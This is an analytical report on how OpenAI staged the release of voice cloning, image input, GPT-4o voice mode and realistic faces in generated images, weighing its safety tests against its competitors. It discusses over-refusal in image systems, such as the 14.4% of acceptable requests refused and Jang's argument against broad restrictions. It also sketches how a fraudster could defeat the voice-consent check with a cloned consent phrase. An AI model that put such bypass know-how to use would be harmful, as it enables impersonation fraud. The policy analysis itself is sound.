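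Someone could still try to imitate a real person by describing their accent, pitch and manner of speaking. A description conveys much less about a voice than a recording does, so the copy would usually be worse. But creating a voice is free, and a customer can make dozens and keep the closest. OpenAI warns that the voices aren't guaranteed to be unique. Its *Service Terms* forbid customers from using the tool to reproduce anyone's voice without express consent, and require them to disclose that the speech is AI-generated.

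### How the terms compare with the 2024 conditions

OpenAI has built a form of the first safeguard. The consent recording replaces the customer's promise with something software can test, which is a real improvement on the partners' rules of 2024. But the test shows only that two recordings contain the same voice and that one of them contains the right words, not that a living person spoke them.

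A fraudster inside an approved company could try to copy a politician's voice by taking a speech from the internet, using a rival's cloning tool to generate the consent phrase in that voice, and uploading the phrase with a clip of the speech. Both recordings would seem to come from the same speaker. OpenAI may check for synthetic speech at this step, but its documentation doesn't mention it. Because the phrase is fixed and public, the fraudster could prepare the recording in advance. A random phrase that had to be read within a short time limit would make this harder, though not impossible with a fast enough cloning tool.

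This weakness makes the limit to eligible customers more important. A company that has dealt with OpenAI's sales team is easier to trace than an anonymous account, and it risks losing its access. OpenAI can also revoke a voice after it is created. If OpenAI opened the function to everyone, these other controls would be much less effective, and stopping determined impostors would depend more on the consent check.

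Outsiders can't confirm the second safeguard, a no-go list, which OpenAI doesn't mention in its instructions for either kind of custom voice. OpenAI might have an undisclosed list, because publishing the names or the similarity threshold could help people get around it. A company could still say that a list exists and roughly how many people it covers, as ElevenLabs has done.

The missing information matters most for prompt-to-voice, which every API customer can now use to create new voices from a description. The consent condition hardly applies to a voice with no original speaker, but OpenAI wanted the no-go list to block any new voice that was too similar to a prominent person's. If OpenAI has no such list, it has opened this function to all API customers without the protection it recommended in 2024. It could reply that a description is too imprecise to produce a convincing copy, which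 is plausible but needs testing. For example, OpenAI could report how often testers produced a voice that listeners mistook for a famous one.

ChatGPT's own voice feature is separate from this customer access. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), it uses predefined voices and has safeguards against imitating a real person, much as OpenAI restricted GPT-4o to preset voices in 2024. The page also describes the clearest progress on tracing: since 31 July 2026, supported GPT-Live audio from ChatGPT and the API has carried the SynthID watermark, and anyone can check supported files with a public tool. Customers can also use copied voices through OpenAI's other speech interfaces, which the announcement doesn't cover. A watermark also helps investigators after a call more than it helps the person who answers it.

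### Rivals sold cloning throughout

Despite OpenAI's caution, customers could already buy voice cloning from start-ups when the company announced its preview, and investors valued ElevenLabs at $1.1 billion in January 2024, according to Entrepreneur.

In March 2025 the nonprofit Consumer Reports examined voice cloning tools from six companies, and its researchers tried to copy a colleague's voice from existing audio. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required them to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the legal right to the voice. Descript required a recorded consent statement, which Consumer Reports said was easy to get around. Resemble AI also made copying somewhat harder. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*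 concludes that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning, and urges companies to add a technical check that the speaker has consented.

The assessment covers a few well-known products at one time, and it measures how easily someone can clone a voice rather than how many people commit fraud with one. But scammers have used cloned voices to pose as relatives in distress. Rahul Sood of Pindrop, a company that sells fraud detection, told Axios in *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) that the pace and believability of such scams had fundamentally changed.

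ElevenLabs replied that it screened customers, used a "voice CAPTCHA" and had a No-Go Voice system that blocked the voices of hundreds of public figures. It said it was also adding signed data to its audio files to record their origin. The researchers encountered only a single tick box, which is hard to reconcile with these claims unless the CAPTCHA applied to only some of the company's cloning tools. Biometric Update notes that ElevenLabs charged $5 to create a clone, which would be unlikely to deter a fraudster.

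If both accounts are accurate, ElevenLabs protected famous people better than ordinary ones. A list of public figures would not protect most people impersonated in family-emergency scams. OpenAI's consent check covers everyone in principle, and OpenAI also controls who can try to clone a voice. By 2025, a competitor was selling voice cloning with one of OpenAI's two safeguards, the list of blocked voices, but without the consent check in the version the researchers tested.

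### Caution, legal exposure or low priority?

OpenAI has kept this restriction for more than two and a half years while rivals sold the same function, so competition hasn't forced OpenAI to lift it. Rivals may have had some influence on the partial unlocking in December 2025. A few months earlier, VentureBeat's *In crowded voice AI market OpenAI bets on instruction following* had described OpenAI competing with ElevenLabs for business customers, and the December announcement offered those customers better brand voices without reporting new safety results. But the market is always crowded, so competition alone can't explain the timing, and OpenAI still selects the customers and caps the number of voices.

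Opening voice cloning to everyone may be a low commercial priority for OpenAI, which could explain the long wait without any special concern for safety. Businesses that want a brand voice probably pay far more than individuals who would spend $5 on a clone, so OpenAI can earn much of the available money from a small group and loses less money by holding back the rest than the size of the market suggests. Voice technology as a whole is not a low priority. OpenAI says that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT using features such as voice and dictation, and it has released several generations of speech models for businesses. It has also improved the quality of its custom voices and extended them to GPT-Live.

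Legal risk has become a stronger reason over time. Consumer Reports argued that products with minimal safeguards may break consumer protection law. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify for relying on little more than a tick box as a safeguard. It cited $3.5 billion in reported losses to impersonation scams in 2025, a figure that includes scams with no cloned voice. The complaint only requests an investigation, but a large company could expect similar complaints if it sold voice cloning with the same safeguards.

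OpenAI also had a broader reason to reduce risk. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) linked the closure of OpenAI's video app Sora to copyright and safety exposure ahead of a planned stock market listing. This may help explain why OpenAI hasn't lifted its limits on voice cloning, though it can't explain the original decision, which came two years earlier.

OpenAI has opened one kind of custom voice, prompt-to-voice, to all customers. Its terms require them to obtain any necessary consent, and they exclude the feature from OpenAI's indemnity, the promise to cover certain legal claims against customers. OpenAI could write similar terms for voices copied from recordings, but it still requires approval for those. Contracts alone evidently don't reassure the company when a user can supply someone else's voice. It may still worry about harm to the people copied,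 or about the lawsuits and bad publicity that would follow, since a contract with a fraudster wouldn't protect OpenAI from either.

OpenAI's choice of customers doesn't show whether it limits voice cloning for safety or commercial reasons. In 2024 it highlighted education, health work and speech loss, while its December 2025 announcement emphasised brands and customer support. That looks like a shift from public benefit to revenue, but choosing customers for profit or for low risk would often lead to the same companies. A bank that hires an actor for its telephone line, for example, is both a profitable customer and unlikely to impersonate anyone.

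Caution, including fear of blame, fits the record best. OpenAI had a name, prices and a launch date in early 2024, then cut the plan back after outsiders objected. It has since opened the less dangerous function to everyone but kept the more dangerous one restricted. Commercial considerations probably made that caution easier to maintain. The evidence for caution would be stronger if OpenAI published how well its consent check works and whether it has a no-go list. Outsiders could then tell whether OpenAI is still waiting for its own conditions to be met or no longer uses them to decide.

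## Why did GPT-4's image input and GPT-4o's voice mode arrive months after they were shown?

OpenAI previewed Voice Engine in 2024 and still offers voice cloning only to selected customers. Two other functions it showed early reached ordinary users within months. GPT-4 could already answer questions about pictures when OpenAI presented it in March 2023, but ChatGPT users didn't get that function until September. In May 2024 the company demonstrated spoken conversation with an updated model, GPT-4o, then postponed even a small trial. In both cases OpenAI released the rest of the model straight away and later added the missing function with parts of it switched off.

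### Image input and the worry about strangers' faces

OpenAI finished training GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, in 2022, according to its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), so the delay wasn't due to unfinished training. The company still had to decide how the model should respond to photographs of people.

A man could photograph a woman on a train and ask the model who she is. If it gives him her name, he may find her workplace or home with a web search. The model might recognise her from its training data, though this works mainly for famous people. The Decoder reports that GPT-4 recognised people such as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but not people with few pictures online. Face-search services such as Clearview AI and PimEyes could identify far more people.

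The model could also check whether the man's photograph shows the same woman as a labelled one, perhaps from a company's staff page. It wouldn't need to have learned her face in training, so it could expose someone who has never been famous.

OpenAI tested both abilities and trained the model to refuse requests for either. The model also refuses to state a person's age or race, or to guess things a photograph can't show, such as someone's job. OpenAI cites privacy law as one of its concerns about faces. Illinois, for example, lets people sue companies that collect scans of their faces without consent.

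### Six months of wider and wider testing

OpenAI began by giving image input to Be My Eyes, an app for blind and partially sighted people, which used GPT-4V to describe photographs taken on a phone. Nearly 200 people tested it from March 2023, and by September 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. They reported errors, such as an invented menu item that the model presented as fact, but noticed that errors became rarer and less serious during the trial. According to The Decoder, the app at one point stopped describing people and blurred their faces, which disappointed many of its blind users.

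More than a thousand other testers used GPT-4V over three months. OpenAI studied samples of their traffic from July and August, looking for requests to identify people, medical questions and attempts to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. One-fifth of the sampled prompts asked for a general explanation or description. These included questions such as "who is this?", which people would evidently often ask out of curiosity.

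The system card is dated 25 September 2023. OpenAI announced image input for ChatGPT the same day, according to Roboflow's *GPT-4 with Vision*, and API access on 6 November. Roboflow, which sells image-analysis software, tried the released model and also found that it refused by design to identify people.

### How OpenAI measured the refusals

To test whether GPT-4V would identify people, OpenAI used public photo collections of celebrities and members of Congress, and pictures of employees to represent less public people. The model refused more than 98% of the time.

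OpenAI also tested how often the model could choose the right answer from five options, and reports that its safeguards reduced accuracy on identifying people to 0%. Guessing would give 20%, so this score reflects refusals. If the model had guessed on the 2% of requests it didn't refuse, it would have been right on about 0.4% of all requests, which rounds to zero, whereas naming everyone correctly would have given 2%. The few answers that got past the refusals were therefore probably mostly wrong, if both figures come from the same pictures, which OpenAI doesn't specify.

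OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless questions about people the model refused, and a model that refused every question about a photograph showing a face would also do very well on the published test. OpenAI called the model's refusals "fairly broad but imperfect" and hoped to allow more questions about people in low-risk contexts later.

In another test, OpenAI turned forbidden text requests into screenshots and reported that the model refused 100% of them, which met the company's internal target. OpenAI disclosed that target only together with the result, and it gave no target for requests to identify people.

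### The voice mode that needed another month

ChatGPT's original voice mode, from 2023, chained three models together. One turned the user's speech into text, a language model wrote a reply without receiving the audio, and a third model read only that reply aloud, in a preset voice.

GPT-4o takes in and produces audio with a single neural network, responding in 320 milliseconds on average, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). This makes conversation much faster, but it also lets the model recognize who is speaking and produce voices other than the one OpenAI chose. In testing, it occasionally replied in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked.

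OpenAI demonstrated the new voice mode on 13 May 2024. Two days later, Willison (2024) warned in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet* that subscribers could already select GPT-4o but didn't yet have the voice improvements. OpenAI planned to release the voice mode first to a small group of ChatGPT Plus subscribers in late June, but on 25 June it announced that it needed one more month "to reach our bar to launch".

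In the post, which 9to5Google (2024) reproduced, OpenAI attributed the delay to improving the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content, working on the user experience, and preparing its infrastructure to serve millions of people with real-time responses. It didn't say what the content was or what standard the model had to meet.

The infrastructure reason explains the delay to the wider launch better than the delay to the first trial, because a small group doesn't need capacity for millions. OpenAI planned to open voice mode to all paying customers in the autumn, according to Engadget's *OpenAI has delayed its seductive ChatGPT voice assistants* (2024). OODA Loop adds that the autumn launch depended on internal safety and reliability checks, and that the delay didn't affect video and screen sharing, which OpenAI was rolling out separately.

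The timing of OpenAI's outside testing supports its claim that safety work was unfinished. More than 100 external testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, worked with versions of the model from early March until late June. In the last of four rounds, 65 of them used voice mode in the iPhone app. OpenAI's original launch date would have left almost no time to fix what those testers found. The system card, published on 8 August, describes the safeguards OpenAI had set for the small trial, which it called a "limited alpha".

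### Keeping the model to its preset voices

To keep GPT-4o to its preset voices, OpenAI trained the model on examples in those voices, then added a classifier that checks the audio as the model generates it. If the voice doesn't match the preset the user chose, the classifier blocks the audio and the conversation ends.

Limiting voice mode to approved voices is easier than screening cloned voices. The classifier in voice mode has to recognise only a handful of approved voices, and can reject any other, such as a politician's or the user's sister's, without a prior sample of it. A no-go list for voice cloning has to cover every prominent person a customer might copy. That difference probably helps explain why OpenAI could open voice mode to millions of people while it kept cloning restricted.

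OpenAI tested the classifier on speech in preset voices other than the chosen one, on clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and on recordings of human speakers. In these tests, it caught 100% of the wrong voices (its recall), both in English and in other languages. Of the conversations it flagged, 96% in English and 95% in other languages actually contained a wrong voice (its precision).

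A recall of 100% is weaker evidence if the test was small. If a classifier misses none of 300 clips, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. OpenAI doesn't give the number of clips. It also counts only "meaningful" deviations from the chosen voice and doesn't define "meaningful".

Precision depends heavily on how many wrong voices the test contains. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the test had 1,000 conversations in a wrong voice and 1,000 in the right one. With 100% recall and 96% precision, the classifier would flag all 1,000 in a wrong voice and about 42 of the 1,000 in the right voice. Now suppose that GPT-4o slips into a wrong voice in one of every 10,000 real conversations. In a million conversations, the classifier would cut off all 100 with a slip and about 42,000 ordinary ones.

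The real number may be much smaller, because OpenAI's test may have included far more ordinary speech. OpenAI does say that the system disconnects more conversations than may be necessary when people aren't speaking English. The published precision figures barely show this problem, since they differ by only one point between English and other languages.

### Refusing to name a speaker

A model that recognises voices could let a user identify the speakers in a secretly recorded conversation. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices. It still answers if the speaker gives a name in the recording, or if the user asks about a famous quotation. For example, the model should name Abraham Lincoln when an unknown person recites "four score and seven years ago", but refuse to identify a celebrity saying an ordinary sentence.

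The test therefore included requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer. OpenAI compared an early version of GPT-4o with the released one. It also tested the model on questions about a speaker's traits. The model should refuse to judge how intelligent someone sounds, but may say cautiously that a speaker seems to have a British accent.

| Share of correct responses | Early GPT-4o | Released GPT-4o |
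|---|---|---|
| Refusing to identify a speaker by voice | 83% | 98% |
| Identifying the speaker of a famous quotation | 70% | 83% |
| Handling questions about a speaker's traits | 60% | 84% |

The released model failed to refuse 2% of the requests it should have refused, down from 17%. It also got better at answering harmless ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from refusing more. This is stronger evidence than the refusal rate for GPT-4V, which has no matching figure for harmless requests. The released model still got about one in six harmless requests wrong.

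GPT-4o's safeguards may work less well in real calls than in tests. For many of its safety tests, OpenAI used Voice Engine to convert written prompts into speech, and it acknowledges that synthetic prompts may not capture background noise or people talking over each other. Testers also saw signs that the safeguards weakened when the audio was poor or when someone interrupted the model. OpenAI calls this evidence anecdotal and doesn't report how often it happened.

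Another worry was that a human-sounding voice might be unusually persuasive. OpenAI tested this on more than 3,800 people in US states without close Senate races. The model's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human recordings, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. OpenAI rated the voice function low risk for persuasion, using thresholds it had registered before the study.

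### Singing and the Sky dispute

OpenAI told GPT-4o not to sing during the limited trial. It also built filters to detect and block music in the model's output, and lists them among its measures against reproducing copyrighted material. It published no test of these filters and said only that it would track how well they worked. Willison told Ars Technica, as quoted by Futurism, that he was "annoyed" by the ban. OpenAI can easily remove the instruction not to sing, since doing so requires no retraining.

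The restriction to preset voices didn't prevent a dispute over one of them. ChatGPT had offered a voice called Sky since September 2023, and many listeners thought it sounded like the actor Scarlett Johansson, who plays an AI assistant in the film *Her*. On the day of the GPT-4o demonstration, Altman posted the single word "her", as Willison noted. A week later, Johansson said she had declined Altman's offer to voice ChatGPT and that her lawyers had written to the company. OpenAI withdrew Sky. It said a different actor had recorded the voice in her natural speaking voice, and that it had never intended the voice to resemble Johansson's.

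The classifier couldn't have prevented a preset voice from resembling a celebrity's, because it checks only that the model sounds like the chosen preset. The consent of the actor who recorded the preset may not settle whether the resemblance is legal. In 1988 a US appeals court allowed the singer Bette Midler to sue Ford over an advertisement in which another singer imitated her.

When OpenAI announced the delay, five weeks after Johansson's statement, it had a legal and reputational reason to be careful with voices, but it didn't mention the dispute among its reasons. The preset rule can't have been a response to Johansson, because ChatGPT had used presets since 2023. OpenAI published the singing ban after the dispute, but copyright alone is enough to explain it. ChatGPT did lose the Sky voice because of the dispute, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*, a help page from October 2026, still doesn't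 list it.

### Did rivals affect the dates?

Google announced a voice assistant, Gemini Live, on 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o's voice mode. In July the French laboratory Kyutai put Moshi, a model that can listen and speak at the same time, online for anyone to try. Google opened Gemini Live to paying subscribers on Android phones in August. BNN Bloomberg called OpenAI's delay a possible setback in an increasingly crowded field.

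Competition doesn't seem to have decided voice mode's release date. Google had just announced a similar product, which gave OpenAI good reason to keep to late June, but OpenAI delayed the release. Gemini Live's release in August can't explain the plan to open voice mode to all paying users in the autumn either, because OpenAI announced that plan in June.

Competition better explains the date of the demonstration. OpenAI showed voice mode on 13 May, one day before Google's developer conference, when its outside testers still had more than a month of work left. A company that wants attention before a rival's event may show a product before it's ready, and the public then sees the remaining work as a delay. OpenAI hasn't said why it chose that date, so this is an inference from the timing, and companies often announce products in the spring. Still, competition would explain why OpenAI promised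 to release voice mode within weeks when it knew its tests were unfinished.

There is also a strong case that OpenAI delayed image input to gather evidence. Google began letting users ask its chatbot Bard about photographs in July 2023, about two months before ChatGPT could do the same. By then OpenAI had been expanding its own trial for four months, and it used what it learned to train the model's refusals. Competition from Google may have sped up the release, but OpenAI didn't simply drop its restriction to catch up, since the model still refused to identify people.

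OpenAI published its image input tests when it released the function, and its voice tests before the planned autumn opening. It also added and improved safeguards before opening each function, as a developer acting on evidence would. But it never said in advance what results would be good enough, and it ran most of the published tests itself, so outsiders cannot tell whether worse scores would have made it wait longer.

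The infrastructure reason is also credible. OpenAI still limits how long people can talk to ChatGPT's current voice model, GPT-Live. As of October 2026, Plus subscribers get three hours in any 24-hour period, the $100 Pro plan allows 15 hours, and the $200 plan allows unlimited use, subject to checks for abuse. Like the cap on Fable 5, these limits could be meant either to save computing power or to increase sales.

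### What still holds in 2026

ChatGPT still offers only preset voices, more than two years after the first trial. The October help page lists nine general voices and 15 more for GPT-Live, most of them for particular languages. Only API customers can create others.

OpenAI may now rely more on the model's own training to keep it from copying voices. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that internal and external testers tried the models without the surrounding safeguards and found that they already followed OpenAI's rules on voice cloning and impersonation. In 2024, OpenAI had described accidental copying as a remaining weakness and relied on the classifier to catch it. The 2026 card doesn't say whether OpenAI still uses that classifier, but it does say that the system checks the model's output during a conversation.

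Testers also examined speaker identification in 2026, but OpenAI published no refusal rate for it, so outsiders cannot compare GPT-Live with GPT-4o's 98%. OpenAI did publish scores on eight other kinds of difficult conversation. On synthetic prompts about self-harm, for example, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.98, against 0.72 for the previous voice model. OpenAI seems to have shifted its attention towards harm to the person talking to the model, perhaps because it had seen what people discussed during two years of voice mode use.

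OpenAI doesn't mention singing in that card, its help page or the July 2026 announcement of GPT-Live. The ban applied to the limited trial in 2024, and these documents don't show whether any version of it remains.

Live video and screen sharing are still limited to eligible subscribers using the mobile apps and the older voice mode that grew out of the 2024 trial, now called Advanced. GPT-Live launched without them in July 2026, when OpenAI said it hoped to add them soon. According to McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*, the company plans to retire Advanced on 11 December 2026 but will keep using it for video and screen sharing until GPT-Live supports them. OpenAI hasn't given a safety reason for the delay, which seems to be due to unfinished engineering on the new model.

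## How did the rules on realistic faces in generated images loosen between 2022 and 2026?

In spring 2022, OpenAI asked testers of its image generator not to share any realistic faces. Three years later, ChatGPT users could make pictures of living politicians. OpenAI had been deciding whose faces its image generators could draw for more than a year before it trained GPT-4V to refuse to name people in photographs. An image generator can harm people without identifying anyone, because users can make convincing fake photographs of real people for fraud, political deception or sexual humiliation.

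### The first count of violations

OpenAI unveiled DALL·E 2, which generates images from written descriptions, on 6 April 2022, according to Kahn's *Move over, Photoshop* (2022). About 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users had access first, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). One early tester described the rules in Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution*. OpenAI banned sexual and violent images and deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people), and asked testers to avoid politics. Testers needed permission from anyone whose photograph they uploaded. No rule stopped them from trying to generate images of celebrities, though the system seemed to blur most faces slightly.

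OpenAI also asked these users not to share realistic images that included faces. On 18 May 2022, OpenAI's Joanne Jang reported the first results in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*. Users had made more than 3 million images. The company's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers had confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations.

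Multiplying the two rates gives fewer than 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 downloaded or shared images. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022) applied the rates to all 3 million images and got about 450 violations. But OpenAI didn't say how many of those images users had downloaded or shared. If they had downloaded or shared one in ten, the total would be under 45.

The count includes only violations the system flagged. Reviewers rejected about 70% of the flags, so many were false alarms. OpenAI published no check of unflagged images that would show how many violations the system missed.

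These data also provide little evidence of what would happen if OpenAI allowed realistic faces, because OpenAI gathered them while asking users not to share such faces. A low rate of misuse under a restriction may mean that the users are harmless or that the restriction works. Jang credited the request with limiting harm and said that OpenAI would continue it. The figures did support OpenAI's next step of admitting up to 1,000 new users a week under the same rule.

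### Invented faces in June

On 21 June OpenAI told testers by email that they could share realistic faces of people who didn't exist. Vice reported that OpenAI added two safeguards at the same time. The system now rejected attempts to create the likeness of any public figure, where it had earlier blocked only political figures, and it refused uploaded photographs of human faces.

OpenAI's stated reason for caution had also changed. In May, Jang had linked the request about faces to the biases that DALL·E had learned from its training data, but the June safeguards dealt with deception. OpenAI later introduced a technique that made images of people more diverse when a prompt didn't specify race or gender. In its internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the technique was applied. If bias was the obstacle to sharing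 faces, OpenAI removed the restriction before it introduced this remedy.

The June safeguards also left a gap. The Decoder pointed out that a fake photograph could do harm without showing anyone famous, for example by showing an invented child in a war zone. OpenAI's rules against deceptive images probably covered that case, but a block on public figures wouldn't stop it.

There is little sign that competition drove this step. Vice mentions volunteer projects such as DALL·E Mini, which the public could already use, but their images were much worse. OpenAI introduced new safeguards along with the new permission, which is consistent with it acting on what it had learned. But it published no error rates for them, so there is evidence that it added protection but not of how well the protection worked.

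Both blocks stayed in place in July, when OpenAI began inviting 1 million people from its waiting list and selling extra image credits. In *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), OpenAI said it also used "advanced techniques" to keep the model from producing realistic faces of real individuals. It said its safety improvements had given it the confidence to invite more users, so restricting some faces apparently helped it open the rest of the model.

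### Stable Diffusion and the return of real faces

In August 2022 the start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could run without OpenAI's restrictions. The company had first given it to just over a thousand researchers. According to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), it lacked the filters that kept DALL·E 2 from depicting public figures. The public release came on 22 August, when Willison linked to it in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* (2022).

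According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, people could download the model's weights under a licence that made them responsible for using it ethically and legally. The software included a safety classifier by default, but its settings could be "readily adjusted". Someone who wanted a fake picture of a politician no longer had to get past OpenAI's filters.

Four weeks later, on 19 September, OpenAI let DALL·E users upload and edit photographs of real people. *Editing photos with faces on DALL·E is back* (Nono.MA, 2022) reproduces OpenAI's email. It said that users missed trying outfits and hairstyles on themselves and editing the backgrounds of family photos, that a reconstructive surgeon had used DALL·E to help patients visualise results, and that filmmakers wanted to edit scenes with people in them. OpenAI also said it had made its filters better at rejecting sexual,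 political and violent content, reduced false alarms, and built new ways to detect and respond to misuse.

This was partly a return to an earlier rule, as the surgeon's example and the words "is back" show. In the early preview, testers could upload a photograph of someone who had consented. OpenAI blocked such uploads in June and allowed them again 90 days later, still requiring consent. It kept the ban on public figures.

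The consent rule relied on the user's honesty, since an uploaded photograph gave little indication of whether its subject had agreed to the edit. DALL·E had no equivalent of the consent recording that OpenAI later required for copied voices, and PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) noted that it was unclear how OpenAI would enforce the rule. Evgen Verzun, a cybersecurity specialist, told Verdict (2022) that enforcement would be difficult and that people had already found ways around the earlier restriction.

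OpenAI's claim about its filters is plausible, but the email gave no rates for missed violations or false alarms. The figures from May came from a period when users couldn't share faces at all.

The timing makes competition a more plausible explanation for this change than for the June one. Verdict's coverage of the change noted that Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, another image generator, had fewer restrictions. Stable Diffusion was also a more relevant competitor than most new products would have been, because it offered the freedom that DALL·E users lacked. Its release could have influenced OpenAI in two ways, though OpenAI mentioned neither. The company might have worried about losing customers to the freer tool, or it might have reasoned that letting people edit their own family photos on DALL·E added little risk once they could do far worse elsewhere.

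OpenAI kept its block on public figures, which suggests it was still being careful and not simply trying to match Stable Diffusion, which had no such block. Gizmodo (2022) called OpenAI's approach relatively conservative and thought the company probably wanted to avoid the deepfaked pornography already spreading through less restricted tools. User demand, better filters and a rival's release probably all contributed to the change, but the public record doesn't show which of them determined its timing.

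Later that month OpenAI removed the waiting list. More than 1.5 million users were then making over 2 million images a day. At the highest rate consistent with the May figures, 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 images, that would mean about 300 confirmed violations a day. This probably overstates the number, since the rate covered only images that people kept or shared, but a rate that looked reassuring in a small trial could still mean many victims at a larger scale.

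In October 2023, OpenAI said it had seen no large-scale misuse of DALL·E 2 for misinformation or disinformation over the previous year, roughly the period since it had allowed real faces again. The statement relies on OpenAI's own monitoring and doesn't cover private harm, such as a fake sexual image of someone sent to their colleagues.

### DALL·E 3 and the block on public figures

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a stricter block on public figures than the one in DALL·E 2. In a trial of an early version, OpenAI analysed more than 100,000 requests and found about 3,500 images, under 2.6% of the total, that contained public figures. Filtering names wasn't enough, because some users hadn't named anyone and a request for "a famous pop-star" could produce an image of a real one.

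OpenAI responded with several safeguards. ChatGPT, through which people used DALL·E 3, refused some requests and rewrote others to remove the person's name. For example, it changed a request for the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii into one for "a political leader" playing it there. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* found that ChatGPT's instructions told it not to create images of politicians or other public figures. OpenAI also expanded a list of blocked names and added a classifier that looked for public figures in the finished image.

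To test the block, OpenAI had GPT-4 write 500 prompts asking for public figures. OpenAI then used a classifier to find faces in the resulting images and GPT-4 to try to identify them, and people reviewed the labels. The early version of DALL·E 3 produced public figures in 2.5% of the images and the released version in none, though the released version's true rate could be as high as about 0.6% at 95% confidence.

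OpenAI then tried 500 prompts from the trial that had seemed especially likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% and the image system blocked another 29.0%. About 0.7% produced a public figure, and the remaining 36.5% or so produced images without one. OpenAI's outside testers also found that they could sometimes get an image of a known person by using keywords that hinted at the person instead of the name.

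This is better evidence than OpenAI gave for either of the 2022 changes, because the test measured what the block was supposed to stop. However, it doesn't show how much the block hindered people with harmless requests. ChatGPT also rewrote a request for an artistic picture of Nelson Mandela, replacing his name with a description of an elderly politician.

Competition doesn't easily explain the block, since OpenAI added protection even though Stable Diffusion had been available for more than a year. OpenAI had a reason to be stricter than before, because its testers had shown that DALL·E 3 could produce realistic images of events that never happened, especially in the style of grainy security-camera footage.

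### From a block to an opt-out

OpenAI reversed the rule on 25 March 2025, when it added GPT-4o's image generation to ChatGPT. DALL·E had been a separate diffusion model, but GPT-4o produced images itself, so it could use its general knowledge and transform users' photographs. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the company would no longer block images of adult public figures, who could opt out of being depicted.

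OpenAI kept its bans on sexual, hateful and certain violent images, and tried to block realistic images of public figures who were minors. It described the new rule as more precise than the old one because the new rule allowed satire, history, education and political speech. A newspaper cartoonist could now ask for a satirical picture of a president, whereas under the DALL·E 3 rules the same request might have produced an unnamed man in a suit.

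Several layers enforced the remaining bans. ChatGPT could decline a request, classifiers could block the prompt or an uploaded photograph, and a separate model trained to reason about OpenAI's policies checked the finished image. In thousands of conversations based on outside testers' attempts to break the rules, the full system avoided forbidden output 97.1% of the time but refused 14.4% of acceptable requests. Without ChatGPT's own refusals, it avoided forbidden output 95.5% of the time and refused 5.9% of acceptable requests, so adding them stopped some forbidden images but more than doubled the false refusals.

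OpenAI also tested the system on prompts modelled on ordinary use. The system refused only 0.7% of acceptable requests, but it avoided forbidden output 93.2% of the time, a worse result than on the deliberate attacks. OpenAI didn't explain the difference.

None of these tests can justify the new rule on public figures, because they measure whether images break OpenAI's policies, and OpenAI had changed those policies to allow pictures of politicians. OpenAI had published a separate test on public figures for DALL·E 3, but it didn't publish one this time. Its report of little misuse of DALL·E 2 doesn't show what happens when public figures are allowed, because that model blocked them. Once again, OpenAI had no published data from a period without the restriction it was lifting.

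OpenAI gave better support for its restriction on images of children. At launch, ChatGPT would not edit uploaded photographs of children, and OpenAI published test results for the classifier that enforced this, which it had adapted from one for Sora, its video generator. On a set of nearly 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97% of the realistic images of children. It also mislabelled more than a fifth of the realistic images of adults as children, because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. OpenAI promised to evaluate whether it could safely allow edits to photographs of children later.

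### Jang's argument and the objections to it

Joanne Jang, who had reported the DALL·E 2 figures in 2022 and now led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, defended the new rules that week. Jang (2025), in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, argues that broad restrictions feel safest but cause losses that go unnoticed. When a model refuses a request, nobody sees the useful or funny picture that someone would have made, whereas a harmful picture attracts attention. People who weigh only the harms they can imagine will therefore restrict too much.

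She adds that employees of an AI company shouldn't decide what people may create, and that people shouldn't have to justify small everyday pleasures against the worst case. A block on public figures also requires the company to decide who is important enough to count as one. She argues that an opt-out lets the people depicted decide for themselves.

The point about unseen losses is sound, and the figures above partly support it, since a system that wrongly refuses 14.4% of acceptable test requests blocks legitimate uses. But the argument includes no estimate of how large the loss is in the case of public figures, or how it compares with the harm. Without one, the same reasoning would favour lifting almost any restriction. Jang expected some people to say that OpenAI was lowering its standards, and replied that this would not do justice to the team's research and debates. She also credited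 more precise technical controls. OpenAI's addendum describes such controls, but the published tests don't show how they performed on the kind of image the company had just allowed.

The opt-out drew immediate criticism. BGR objected that it let ChatGPT easily create deepfakes. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) observed that the public had already generated many images of public figures, and that politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know they could. An opt-out protects only people who know about it, and a local councillor in Australia, for example, may never read an American company's safety documents.

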